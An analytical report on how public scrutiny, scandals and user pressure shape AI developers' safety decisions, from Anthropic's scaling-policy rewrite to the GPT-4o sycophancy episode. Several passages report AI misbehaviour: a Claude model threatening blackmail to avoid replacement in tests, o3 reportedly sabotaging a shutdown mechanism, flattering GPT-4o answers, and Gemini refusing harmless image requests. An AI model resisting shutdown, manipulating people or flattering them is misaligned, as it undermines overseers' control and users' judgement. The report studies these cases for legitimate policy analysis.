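The old promise had been weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, traces an escape clause back to the first version in 2023. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, it could do so if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could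 always revise the policy, and he acknowledges that readers could easily have got the impression of a binding commitment.

Observers disagree about whether the change made Anthropic less careful. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise from an AI laboratory worthless. Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first but became more favourable. They stress that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on risk, including risks from some models it uses only internally. They also accept that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could trigger very expensive precautions.

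They worry mainly that public attention will put less pressure on Anthropic under the new policy. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought the company heavy criticism and perhaps government intervention. They argue that a report admitting the risk and justifying the release anyway will not provoke the same reaction. The new policy still relies on some public pressure, since Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress. But it calls these goals "not hard commitments", so critics have weaker grounds for accusing the company when it misses one.

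None of Anthropic's stated reasons involves its own fame. The company may have had commercial motives it didn't disclose, but the explanation it gave, fear of careless rivals, would apply equally to an unknown developer. Another dispute that month showed why Anthropic might fear its rivals. Hours after Anthropic lost its work with the Defense Department for refusing some military uses, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios.

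### Models that companies held back

Six weeks after rewriting the policy, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at hacking. The new policy probably did not require this, since it promises delays only for far more capable models. About two months later, in June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that it believed it could safely offer to everyone, according to *Three Labs With a Plan and a Memorandum*.

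A two-month delay is costly. Ball, in *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, points out that developers earn back much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. But the announcement brought Anthropic enormous publicity, and limited access made the model harder for rivals to copy. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes how cheaper open models, mainly from China, are trained on the outputs of leading models once those models are public. So a developer could restrict access partly to protect its investment, though Anthropic would presumably have earned more by selling Mythos to everyone.

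OpenAI has also held models back while it was the most famous developer in the field. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model with publicly downloadable weights because the company wanted to run more safety tests and could not recall the weights once they were published. OpenAI released the model about a month later. Like Mythos, the model posed a risk that its developer could not easily fix after launch, whereas a chatbot that gives bad answers can be changed the next day. This difference may explain better than fame does why the same companies rush some products and delay others.

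Governments have imposed restraint too. On June 2, 2026, an American executive order asked companies to submit models voluntarily for safety tests 30 days before general release. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the original plan was reportedly for 90 days, but lobbying shortened it. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-vetted customers. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". The limited release is therefore poor evidence that public attention made OpenAI more careful, unless public concern had first moved the government to act.

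### Fame, rivals and money

Competition appears in almost every account of a hurried launch, but public attention played a clear part only in Google's case. Google's executives first cited the company's reputation as a reason to wait, but the company changed its internal plans within weeks of ChatGPT's success. Public attention probably also influenced the date of GPT-4o's launch and OpenAI's code red. Fear of competitors is enough to explain Microsoft's early investments and Anthropic's new policy, and public attention adds little to that explanation.

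The influence of investors is hard to separate from that of public attention. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model needs investors to finance the next one, and a famous launch helps attract them. An April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, summarised by Tech Brew, used internal documents to argue that commercial pressure had diluted OpenAI's safety commitments. Commercial pressure can include investors' demands, the need for revenue and the fear of losing users. Showing how much of it came from public attention would require evidence that separates these sources.

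The people who supplied this evidence also had personal interests. The New Yorker relied on memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had tried to remove Altman. It also relied on more than 200 pages of notes by Amodei, who now runs a competitor. Leike joined the same competitor after leaving OpenAI. Employees who lost an argument about safety have more reason to speak to a journalist than those who thought the tests were adequate. Their accounts may be accurate, but the public record overrepresents their views among the staff.

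Documents written at the time deserve more weight than later recollections. Google's slides and Schillace's email were written for colleagues, not to persuade the public. But somebody chose to leak them, so they are a selected sample. Evidence of restraint is less likely to leak than documents like these. The public knows about the delays to Mythos and OpenAI's downloadable model because the companies announced them.

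## Public scandals and what companies changed

Companies make most launch decisions in private, but when a scandal breaks, outsiders can see both the fault and the company's response. Eight scandals from 2023 to 2026 allow a rough test of the idea that public attention makes companies quickly fix faults that are visible, embarrassing and cheap to repair, but does little to make them fix hidden or costly ones. The table measures the time to act from the first wide publicity to the company's first substantial change.

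| Scandal | What came out | Time to act | What the company changed | Whether the change lasted | Regulators and courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Hostile replies in long conversations | Days | Limited conversations to five questions | Loosened within a week; disturbing replies again in 2024 | No visible role |
| Google's image generator, February 2024 | Historically inaccurate pictures of people | Days | Stopped making pictures of people | Pictures of people returned after six months, with new tests | No visible role |
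| Google's AI Overviews, May 2024 | Absurd and dangerous answers to searches | About a week | More than a dozen technical changes | Partly; misleading health answers in 2026 | No visible role |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | Staff who left could lose their shares for criticising the company | Six days | Dropped the terms for most former staff | Yes | Complaint to a regulator, after the change |
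| Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, October 2024 | A lawsuit over a teenage user's suicide | Warnings at once, a ban after a year | Ended open-ended chats for minors | Yes, but a new owner could reverse it | Lawsuits and state investigations |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Praise of Hitler from xAI's chatbot | Hours | Deleted posts and removed faulty instructions | Another scandal within six months | A Turkish court blocked other offensive posts |
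| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Rules that allowed romantic conversations with children | Before publication | Deleted the passages, then limited teenagers' access | Yes, and Meta tightened the limits | A Senate inquiry and state attorneys general |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Sexual images of real people, including minors | About a week | Limited the tool to paying users, then blocked some edits | Partly; reporters still obtained such images in February | Investigations and temporary bans in several countries |

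### Bing before and after the headlines

In February 2023, Microsoft released its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users. As Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. The newspaper put the exchange on its front page. On February 17, ten days after unveiling the chatbot, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and fifty a day, according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*.

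Microsoft gave up little by imposing the limit. According to its post *The new Bing & Edge*, the vast majority of users found their answers within five questions, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft had already found that conversations of 15 or more questions could lead to replies in a tone it did not intend. Search Engine Land reported that the company raised the limit to six questions after five days, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported that the limit had reached 30 by June.

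Microsoft may have improved the chatbot before loosening the limit, so the change was not necessarily a retreat. But the problem came back. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, report that the renamed chatbot told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care if they lived or died. Microsoft blamed users who had deliberately tried to get around its filters, and it strengthened those filters. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who had received a disturbing reply about suicide, said he had used no tricks.

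The case is especially informative because somebody had reported the same behaviour earlier, without publicity. Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India since late 2020. On November 23, 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on the company's support forum that Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed" and told him that nobody would listen if he reported it. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who later found the post, thought the Microsoft representative who answered had no idea what was going on. Microsoft launched the new Bing eleven weeks after Gupta's complaint.

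Microsoft's Kevin Scott told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right, but a user had apparently found one outside the lab three months earlier and complained about it on a forum. Microsoft took no visible action after that complaint, though it acted within days of a front-page story.

This is one of the closest comparisons in the public record between a publicized fault and the same fault without publicity, but it is imperfect. Mollman's magazine, Fortune, could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were real, and Microsoft may have made changes it did not announce. The new Bing was also a much more important product than the Indian test. Publicity may have worked by alerting people who could fix the problem, rather than by making them fear for the company's reputation. If so, a better complaints system might have done the same.

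### What Google fixed in its search answers

Public attention can lead companies to fix conspicuous mistakes while many ordinary ones remain, as happened with Google's AI Overviews, the feature that recommended glue for pizza sauce. The feature also advised people to eat rocks. In its explanation, *AI Overviews*, Google said that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that one of the few pages on the subject was a satire that a geological software company had republished. Google then limited its use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing AI answers for some kinds of search.

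Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. It said that AI answers had broken its content rules in fewer than one in seven million of the distinct searches where they appeared. That figure covers harmful or obscene content and doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong.

Google showed AI answers on fewer searches after the scandal, but the cutback was temporary, and the scandal can explain only part of it. Search Engine Land reported data from BrightEdge, a marketing technology company, in which the share of searches with an AI answer fell from 11% to 7% during June 2024. TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?* notes that the share had been falling since April, before the scandal, when it was about 15%. According to BrightEdge's *One Year Into Google AI Overviews*, the share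 was above 11% again about a year after the launch.

AI Overviews still gave many inaccurate answers. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) reports an analysis that the start-up Oumi carried out for The New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 searches and found that 85% of the answers were accurate with one Google model and 91% with its successor. The questions came from a benchmark designed to be hard for AI models, so the error rate in everyday searches may be lower. But even a few percent would mean an enormous number of wrong answers, and ordinary errors such as wrong dates attract less public attention than absurd ones. Google had commercial reasons to adopt the newer model anyway, so the improvement is little evidence that public scrutiny had an effect.

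In a second scandal, in January 2026, Google's fix closely matched what the press had reported. The Guardian found that Google's AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that they vary with age, sex and ethnicity, so patients could have wrongly concluded that their results were normal. Google then removed the answers for specific phrases the newspaper had flagged (Business Standard, *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*), but not for health searches as a whole, as Android Authority pointed out.

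At first, a search for "lft reference range", a shorter version of the same question, could still produce an AI answer. Hours after The Guardian reported this, that answer had gone too, according to iAfrica. Answers about cancer and mental health that experts had also criticised stayed up. Google said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that many were not inaccurate. In 2024 the company had said it did not "simply 'fix' queries one by one", but what it did here looked very similar from the outside.

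### Hidden faults and costly repairs

OpenAI's exit agreements are a counterexample to the idea that attention does little about hidden faults. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company. They could lose all the shares they had earned if they refused to sign, and they could not admit that the agreement existed (Vox, quoted in Willison, 2024). Six days later OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). It also released them from the promise, unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

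In a leaked message that Hasnain quotes from Vox, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Sam Altman said he had not known about it, but Gizmodo described leaked documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that suggested he had. Even by Kwon's account, OpenAI had known about the problem for weeks and resolved it only after the story came out.

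OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's shares, so dropping the threat to do so cost it little money. Its apology, which NBC Los Angeles reported, also came before any regulator had acted. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. OpenAI has since updated its policy on whistleblowers. However, The Information notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws that would protect whistleblowers. The companies were more willing to make voluntary changes, which they could later reverse, than to accept legal requirements.

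Character.AI made easy changes soon after a scandal but took longer to make one that meant giving up part of its audience. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Character.AI immediately announced warnings that would direct users to a suicide helpline, and in December it introduced a separate model for teenagers. It took another ten months to announce that it would end open-ended conversations for minors. By then it faced several lawsuits, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

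Attention alone therefore did not produce the costlier change. The lawsuit attracted more attention, but it also threatened the company with damages and led several states to investigate. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports early questions about how well the company could identify minors.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Forty attorneys general warned that the company's restrictions were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, 2026). In November, state officials tried to stop a sale of users' chat histories, which they said included explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026). Concern for its reputation restrains a company only while it expects future business, and a bankrupt company may not expect any.

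Meta also made the easy change first. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal rules that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and deleted those passages after Reuters asked about them. It announced temporary limits for teenagers two weeks later, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend their access to its AI characters. The suspension came shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety, so the threat of a court judgment may have mattered more than the original story.

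Grok's two scandals suggest that public attention to a fault is not enough to get it properly fixed. In July 2025, xAI deleted Grok's antisemitic posts within hours and soon removed the instructions it blamed for them. Both the fix and, apparently, the scandal cost xAI almost nothing. Six days after the posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

The sexualised images of January 2026 were at least as visible and embarrassing, but xAI had marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and strict limits would have removed part of its appeal. The company first limited image generation on its social network, X, to paying subscribers, which did more to protect its revenue than to protect the people in the pictures. About a week later, it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes, after Indonesia and Malaysia had suspended access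 to Grok and Britain's regulator had opened an investigation.

These cases support a modified version of the hypothesis. Whether the public hears of a fault depends largely on whether it is hidden. Once the public knows, how quickly and thoroughly a company fixes the fault seems to depend more on how much the company would lose by fixing it. OpenAI quickly dropped a hidden clause that it could do without, while xAI only partly fixed a fault that everyone could see.

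Google's image generator is a less clear example, because the company stopped offering pictures of people, a popular use, for six months. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong*, explains that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people and to avoid the violent or sexual images earlier generators had made. The tool showed that range even where it was historically inaccurate, and it also refused harmless requests. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, describes complaints that the results were "woke". According to Google's *New in Gemini*, pictures of people returned in August 2024, first for paying users and with more testing.

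The public therefore punished a clumsy precaution as well as a careless launch. Attention makes companies avoid embarrassment, but that doesn't always reduce harm. A developer could respond by testing its precautions better, as Google said it would, or by taking fewer of them.

### The penalty for candour

A company can also cause a scandal by reporting its own model's faults. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. One test described in the card put the model in a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The testers had left the model only two options, accepting the replacement or resorting to manipulation, and it often threatened to expose the affair. In another test, the model reported apparently unethical use to the authorities.

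Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, describes headlines about blackmail and deception by an Anthropic model, and critics who said the results made them distrust both the model and the company. Anthropic had launched the model with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had. Goldman feared that other developers would disclose less because of the backlash.

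Readers of the headlines might also have thought that only Claude resorted to blackmail, when Anthropic was simply the company that had reported it. A month later Anthropic published similar tests of models from several companies, and leading models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also resorted to blackmail.

A small change to the game by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues shows how this could weaken the scrutiny effect. In the original, coverage is equally accurate about safe and unsafe products. Suppose instead that it correctly identifies a safe product with probability s and an unsafe one with probability d. Safe development then pays only when

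x(s + d − 1)b > c,

where x is again the share of users who follow reliable coverage, b the developer's gain from an adoption and c the cost of safety. In the earlier example, where b was four times c and both probabilities were 0.9, x had to exceed 31%. If alarming stories about honest disclosures reduce s to 0.6, x must exceed 50%. At 0.35, safety brings no net gain even if every user follows the news.

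Economic theory also suggests why companies might disclose bad results anyway. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if buyers know a seller has information and assume the worst when the seller withholds it, all but the worst sellers do better by revealing it. But few chatbot users know which tests a developer should have run, so they are unlikely to notice when a result is missing. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, said that the people who need such information are "a minority in the world".

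The timing makes it hard to tell whether the backlash changed anyone's behaviour. Goldman mentions the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing one for GPT-4.1, but both lapses came before the headlines about Claude. OpenAI's new website for safety test results was a move towards more disclosure, but it also appeared too early to be a response to the backlash.

Later evidence is mixed. xAI published its card for Grok 4 late, after the backlash, but the company had no strong record of openness before then. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, including unflattering results. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was about twice as long as the one that had drawn the backlash, so the backlash did not stop Anthropic from publishing. By then, though, a California law required large developers to publish some safety information, so disclosure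 was no longer entirely voluntary.

Staying silent does not always keep a company out of the news either. Within days of OpenAI launching its new website, Palisade Research, an outside testing group, reported that the company's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. If outsiders are likely to find a fault, a developer may prefer to announce it first and explain it in its own words. This incentive is weaker for models that outsiders cannot use.

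A developer could try to avoid bad headlines without publishing less, by describing an alarming result in duller language or by not running a test that might produce one. Outsiders would have trouble detecting either choice, so the lack of an obvious decline in disclosure is only weak evidence that bad headlines have not made developers less candid.

### Why scandals are a biased sample

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give three examples of media pressure changing a company's behaviour: Google's AI Overviews, OpenAI's exit agreements and Apple's handling of Siri recordings. Apple apologised and began asking for users' permission after The Guardian reported that contractors were listening to private conversations. Because the pressure worked in all three cases, they can't be used to estimate how often it works.

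A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose AI products have 1,000 faults, of which 100 are visible and cheap to repair and 900 are hidden or expensive to repair. Of the first group, 80 become scandals, and of the second, only 20 do. If companies repair 90% of those 80 faults (72) and 30% of those 20 (6), a researcher who collects all 100 scandals will find that companies repaired 78 of the faults involved. But publicity will have led companies to repair fewer than 8% of all 1,000 faults.

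Press coverage adds to the bias, since a company's apology or retreat makes a second news story. Scandals also tend to break when a product is at its worst, often just after launch, and some improvement would usually follow anyway. A fairer study would list faults, perhaps from complaints or independent tests, and compare repairs between those that reached the press and those that did not. Such a study would include Gupta's complaint about Sydney even if Roose had never spoken to the chatbot.

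A sample of scandals can also understate the effect of scrutiny, because it leaves out the faults that companies prevent for fear of bad publicity. Google's decision to keep LaMDA from the public before ChatGPT appeared may be an example. The workplace safety studies captured this kind of deterrence because they covered employers near the one in the news.

Such lessons do not seem to spread reliably among AI companies. Scott said that Microsoft had learned from Tay, a chatbot it withdrew in 2016 after it posted racist and sexist messages, but the company still launched Bing with Sydney's faults. In August 2025, when Character.AI had been in the news for ten months over its treatment of minors, Reuters obtained Meta's rules, which still allowed romantic conversations with children.

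## Pressure from users, customers, staff and investors

Users, business customers, employees and investors can put pressure on a company without waiting for a scandal. They can leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit", or stay and complain, which he called "voice". Either can make a developer more careful, but only if the people who leave or complain want more caution. The history of OpenAI's GPT-4o model suggests that users often want something else.

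### The flattering update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. By that April, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success. Engineers built many candidate versions, kept a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, and tested them on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it.

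The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it flattered people too much and did too much to keep them talking. OpenAI launched it anyway, finishing the rollout on April 25. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company weighed its testers' unease against good test results and "positive signals from the users", and made the wrong choice. It had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for flattery, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

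About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. After OpenAI updated the model, some of them quickly began posting ridiculous examples of its sycophancy. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday, April 28.

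In this case users' ordinary behaviour had favoured the flattering version, but public ridicule got it withdrawn within days. But OpenAI went back only as far as a version from March, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding, and Altman himself soon described that version as still too flattering. The company also promised to block future launches over problems of this kind, even when tests on users looked good.

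### Why flattery wins users

Experiments outside OpenAI have produced similar results to its own tests. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers then asked 800 participants to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that did not flatter them. Those who used the flattering version came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

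The participants reported what they intended to do, without being told that one version might harm their judgement. A stricter experiment would describe the risk and ask people to give up some money or quality to avoid it. Even so, the result points to a kind of fault that the scrutiny effect is poor at correcting, because people enjoy the behaviour that harms them.

The game by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues can include such a fault with one more term. Suppose that a share y of users choose a product by how it makes them feel, and that they are more likely to adopt the unsafe, flattering version by a probability e. Safe development then pays only when

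x(2q − 1)b > c + yeb.

The other symbols mean the same as before. In the earlier example, x (the share of users who follow reliable coverage) had to exceed 31%. If half of all users choose by feeling and flattery makes them 20 percentage points more likely to adopt, x must exceed 44%. These values for y and e are only illustrations, but they show how a large, contented user base could raise the amount of scrutiny needed to make safety worthwhile for a developer.

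### Users in distress

In March 2025, before the flattering update, Altman and other leaders at OpenAI began receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, killed himself that April after discussing suicide with the chatbot, and his parents sued OpenAI in August.

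OpenAI had some warning that heavy use could be a bad sign. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unhappy people may use it more, so the study does not prove that the chatbot harmed them. Even so, if a company measures success by daily visits, some of its most troubled users will add to that measure.

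### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. The new model's replies were less flattering and more likely to challenge delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media later found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

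Many users hated the change. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes one who wrote of having "lost my only friend overnight", and others who compared the new model to an overworked secretary. Some users also cancelled their subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025). OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within a week.

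*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the protest's hashtag, #keep4o. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and in 13% they described depending on it for work. Posts with complaints about losing a choice were more likely to mention users' rights, and Lai thinks the forced change turned private disappointment into a collective protest. All the posts were in English and came from only 381 accounts, so they represent a vocal minority of the 700 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

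OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a better product, and it is unclear how far safety motivated its removal of GPT-4o. In response to the protest, OpenAI restored a model that was riskier for some of the people who wanted it most. At least some of those users had good reasons for wanting it. One man told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, and some autistic users relied on it to organise their thoughts.

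The pressure for a warmer chatbot continued. In October, two months before Altman's "code red", Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he said the safer version was not connecting with users, and that he linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Also in October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again.

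OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Despite their size, these groups are a tiny fraction of the business and would barely affect an average taken over all users.

### Why the second protest failed

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that its newer models had become warmer and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company gave another reason in private, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. The report cites people briefed on the decision who said that OpenAI had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. A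 California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm to ChatGPT users.

This time OpenAI did not give in. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and some users objected to the new models' guardrails, which discouraged the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate the model on their own computers. The campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 by default and free users could not choose GPT-4o.

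The contrast between August and February suggests that OpenAI responded more to how many customers it might lose than to how strongly they felt. By February most users had switched to other models and the lawsuits had made this one more expensive to keep, so OpenAI could remove a risky product without losing much. In the same announcement, it promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" in its other models, which far more people used.

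The campaign was still going in October, when its main petition had 23,930 signatures, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 量子位. By then, supporters had reduced their demands from keeping the model in ChatGPT to publishing its weights, or at least promising not to delete them. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but OpenAI plans to shut down the last general versions there on January 14, 2027.

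### Claude's downloads and the ChatGPT boycott

In early 2026 some users appeared to reward restraint. Claude topped Apple's download chart after Anthropic refused some military uses of its models. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Defense Department, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT.

Download chart rankings measure new installations over a short period, so they are weak evidence of how many people keep using an app. The dispute was also front-page news, and some people may have downloaded Claude out of curiosity or to show their opposition to the government. The publicity alone could have produced part of the rise, even if Anthropic had done nothing admirable.

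The users did not reward every kind of caution, either. Only a week earlier, as Axios noted, Anthropic had narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models. Claude still reached the top of the chart, even though that change concerned far more severe risks than a chatbot's everyday faults. A refusal to help with surveillance is easy to understand and has an obvious opponent, unlike a revised clause about competitors' safeguards.

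It is harder to establish how many people left ChatGPT. Pledges on a campaign website do not show who cancelled, and people who delete an app can reinstall it. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users at the time, so even a million departures would have been about one user in 900. The company reached a billion users later than it had hoped, but better rival products could explain the delay just as well as a boycott.

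OpenAI kept the contract but amended it within days to add wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. Journalists and employees were objecting at the same time as users, so the amendment cannot be credited to the boycott alone. Anthropic grew rapidly despite losing the department's business. Its annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May, according to Quartz (2026), though most of that growth probably had little to do with the dispute.

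### What people tell pollsters

In surveys, the public sounds much more cautious than the users who campaigned for GPT-4o. *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, from the non-profit Just Capital, reports a poll of 1,000 American adults on August 18, 2026, shortly before public attention surged. In the poll, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully, as did 78% of people who used AI every day.

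| | All adults | Daily AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Support pausing or slowing AI development | 72% | 78% |
| Would trust AI models more after a slowdown | 55% | 72% |
| See more competition from Chinese models as a major problem in a pause | 33% | 46% |
| See lost American technological or military dominance as a major problem in a pause | 40% | 45% |

The daily users therefore supported a pause even though they saw more disadvantages in it. But the question mentioned the benefit of slowing down without requiring anyone to give anything up. A person can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still switch to whichever chatbot improves fastest, because staying with a slow company would not slow the others. The laboratories in Gan's model face the same problem.

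People who supported a pause also differed in what concerned them most. When Just Capital asked, 21% chose data privacy and security, 20% chose AI safety, including loss of control, and 16% chose accuracy. Nearly a quarter named no particular concern. A developer trying to win them over could reasonably start with privacy and accuracy, which also make a product easier to sell.

Distrust does not seem to keep people from using AI. GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* draws on a 2025 survey in which more than 30,000 people in 33 markets rated how well 21 types of company fulfil their responsibilities to society. In the United States and Britain, technology companies ranked among the top five, while AI companies ranked much lower. AI companies did better in China and Kenya. Americans rated the industry rather poorly in a year when ChatGPT gained hundreds of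 millions of users worldwide. When customers distrust the whole industry, a company may lose little by disappointing them again, or it may gain a lot by standing out, and the survey does not show which is true.

### Business customers

Businesses can demand evidence of safety more easily than individuals can, since they can employ people to read it. As the transparency scores suggested, developers that sell mainly to businesses disclose more about their models' risks. But a business that builds a product on someone else's model also depends on that model staying available and improving.

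Two episodes from 2026 show how this dependence can turn customers against restraint. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it quietly reduced the model's performance for customers who were building their own AI software or hardware. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* describes the backlash, after which the company agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model but kept the limit. Customers had reason to suspect that the limit was meant to hinder competitors, which would not be a form of caution, as slowing down risky AI research would be.

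The other episode followed the AI executives' calls for a slowdown that September. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the calls had worried some start-ups that buy Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A start-up may have promised its investors a product that only works with next year's model, so a delay that makes the model safer could ruin the start-up.

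Many larger customers care more about price than about safety or speed. Quartz reported in June that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months, and that other firms were holding back until they could show a return on their spending. A year earlier, The Information's *Applied AI* newsletter had described companies cancelling ChatGPT subscriptions in search of the cheapest chatbot. Such customers neither ask developers to hurry nor give them a reason to pay for longer tests.

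### Staff and recruits

Employees see faults that users cannot, and a frontier developer can't easily replace its best researchers, so one researcher's departure matters far more than one user's. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on this bargaining power, and Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is a well-known example.

OpenAI's treatment of companion chatbots lets us roughly compare staff influence before and after the company became famous. In 2020 one of its customers was Replika, an app whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's technology with questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued over whether to keep supplying Replika. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using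 its tools for adult content.

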